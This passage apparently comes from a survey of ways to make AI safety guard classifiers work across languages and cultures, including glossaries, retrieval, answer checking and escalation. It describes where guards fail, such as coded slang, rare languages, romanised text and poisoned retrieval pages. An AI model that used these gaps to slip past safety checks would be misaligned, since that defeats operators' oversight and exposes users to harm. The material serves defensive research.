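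It's hard to say which method is best because each team used its own test, but real local text seems to help a lot. A thousand labelled prompts from Taiwan fixed most of what Llama Guard 3 missed there, while tens of thousands of adapted English examples added about a point.

### Adding rules and facts at run time

Fine-tuning takes time, and slang can change before a new guard is ready. An operator can instead put the missing information into the guard's input. The prompt template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) shows how this works for rules. It contains a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and an instruction to give a verdict and name any categories violated. The operator can change the rules by editing the list, provided the guard follows it.

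Zhao and colleagues' test of BabelGuard showed that a written rule can help a guard that has never seen it before. But a general rule doesn't supply local facts. When Chu and colleagues gave OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard the same general categories as Llama Guard, it wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless Taiwanese prompts, more than any other guard in the test.

A more specific rule might prevent some false alarms. In the same test, 18 of the 21 harmless prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged in strict mode were about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. If a guard takes a written policy as input, the operator could add that ordinary political discussion is allowed.

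The operator can keep a glossary of slang and check each message for its terms before the guard processes the message. If the message contains "snow", the system adds a note that the word can mean cocaine. A glossary of 10,000 terms at 30 tokens each would come to 300,000 tokens, too many to add to every message. Including only the matching entries might add 60 tokens to a message with two glossary terms, and a guard processes extra input quickly.

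The note gives the guard a term's possible meanings, and the guard still decides whether a question about snow is about skiing, whereas a word list flags every match. There is some evidence that models can use such help. In de Kock and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 defined far more Incels terms correctly when it had full instructions and example posts. A small guard may use the information less well. It may also treat the note as a sign of harm and flag a harmless question about skiing.

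A glossary also fails on terms that nobody has added and on altered spellings. Public dictionaries lack many of the relevant meanings, so someone who knows the group has to keep the list current.

Retrieval is a broader version of the same idea. The system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the message and adds the best ones. It could find that sky lanterns have forced airports to cancel flights, even if the request never mentions danger. But irrelevant passages may also change the verdict, a concern *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* investigates. If the collection includes pages that anyone can edit, an attacker could plant a harmless definition of a coded term. Before using either method, a team should test that the guard doesn't start flagging harmless messages when the same notes are attached.

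### Judging the answer or the action

A guard may not need prior knowledge of a term if the policy model's answer explains it. Someone might ask for a drug recipe using the drug's street name, and the answer might list the chemicals. The guard can then detect the harm from the chemicals alone.

The cultural results in the SEA-Guard table support this. In the local languages, Qwen3Guard scores 47.6 on requests and 71.1 on answers, and Llama Guard 3 scores 44.1 and 65.2. The share of harmful items probably doesn't explain the gain, because harmful answers were probably rarer than harmful requests, which would lower AUPRC. But ShieldGemma didn't do better on answers than on requests in the local languages, so a guard that does well on requests isn't always the best choice for answers.

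IndicGuard's results are less encouraging for cultural harm. In each of the six languages it was not trained on, its overall F1 was higher on answers than on requests. For the culturally adapted items, F1 was lower on answers in all six, though only barely in Dogri. In Maithili, for example, F1 on these items was 80.5 for requests and 75.2 for answers.

The method fails when the answer is as hard for the guard to read as the request. A policy model usually replies in the user's language and may copy the user's slang. The answer to the sky lantern request would be a cheerful post about a festival, with no more sign of danger than the request. Reading the request and answer together helps when the user explains a code along the way, but not when the user and the policy model already know it.

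An agent's actions are often easier to judge, because a bank transfer or a deleted file looks much the same in any language. Gemini 3.8 Flash could judge them without seeing the user's request. The request still matters when the danger depends on what the user wanted, and the guard still has to understand Hausa if the action is posting a message in Hausa.

Checking answers also takes more compute than checking requests alone, because the policy model has to generate an answer before the guard can reject it. If users see the answer as the model writes it, they may read some of the harmful part before the guard stops it.

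### Escalating what the guard can't read

The system can send difficult messages to a larger model or a human speaker, but it has to find them first, and the guard's own score is a poor way to do that. A guard that can't read a message may give it a score of 0.02, the same score it might give a clearly safe message. A two-stage system that escalates only middling scores won't escalate it.

Routing by language is a better start, because the operator can pick the languages where the guard's measured recall is low. The number of characters per token is another signal that takes little compute. If it is unusually low for the message's script, the message may contain a rare language, odd spelling or romanised text. Neither check would catch a coded word in a fluent sentence.

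An operator could look for languages where the guard is weak, without using harmful data, by adapting the sentiment test that Verma and colleagues used. The guard's base model and the policy model would judge the same translated reviews. If the policy model got 90% right in Wolof and the guard's base model got 55%, where guessing gives 50%, Wolof would be a strong candidate for escalation. This screen is rough, because OmniGuard sometimes detected harm fairly well in languages where Llama's sentiment judgements were close to guessing.

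Another method is to ask a model several times and see whether its answers agree. To label SEA-Guard's training data, Tasawong and colleagues had a model reason about each example ten times and rate it on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If six runs end in "safe" and four in "harmful", the average is 0.4, which counts as sensitive. A single run would not have shown this disagreement. The method is more than 100 times slower than an ordinary guard, so it suits labelling or a small sample of traffic. It also can't reveal a term the model has never learned, because the model may take the word literally in all ten runs and rate the message safe each time.

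A system can also run two different guards and escalate any message that only one of them flags. This misses harmful messages that both guards lack the knowledge to recognize, and guards with the same base model or training data will share many of those gaps.

Escalating to a larger model helps only if that model has knowledge the guard lacks. Joshi and colleagues compared CultureGuard with general models on CultureGuard's test set, giving them all the same written categories. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had an F1 of 84.6 on requests, while CultureGuard, with 8 billion, had 85.2. CultureGuard had the advantage of training on similar data, but the result still shows that escalating to a model 50 times larger may not help. The operator should choose the second model by its recall in the languages it will screen.

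People who speak the language are best at understanding local references and new slang, at least when they know the group involved. If the system sends them 1,000 messages a day in one language and each takes 30 seconds to judge, the work takes a little over eight hours and costs about $150 a day at the $18 an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid their annotators. That cost is manageable for one language, but a user won't wait hours for an answer, so the system has to hold the request, refuse it or let a weaker model answer in the meantime.

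Human reviewers are probably more useful for finding gaps than for screening live traffic. They can review a small random sample of the messages that the guard passed. Unlike the other checks, this one doesn't depend on a message looking unusual. Each miss they find can be added to the glossary the same day and used as a training example later.

The table sets each remedy against the three kinds of missing knowledge. Some entries rest on inference, especially those for slang.

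| Remedy | Language or script | Local fact or norm | Slang or coded speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a shared layer | Strong where the policy model reads the language well | Uncertain, because the activations may not mark a broken taboo as harmful | Plausible if the policy model knows the term |
| Translation | Useful where translators are good, weaker in rare languages and dialects | Little help | Often loses the second meaning |
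| Regional fine-tuning | Strong, with some transfer to related languages | Useful with local data; adapted English data adds little | Strong until the slang changes |
| Written policy, glossary or retrieval | Little help | Useful if the guard can apply the rule or fact | Useful for terms on the list |
| Judging the answer or action | Useful for actions, but fails if the answer is in the same language | Useful when the answer spells out the harm | Useful when the answer uses plain words |
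| Larger model or human speaker | Strong, because unfamiliar languages are easy to detect | Human speakers are best; larger models vary | Useful once found, but hard to detect |
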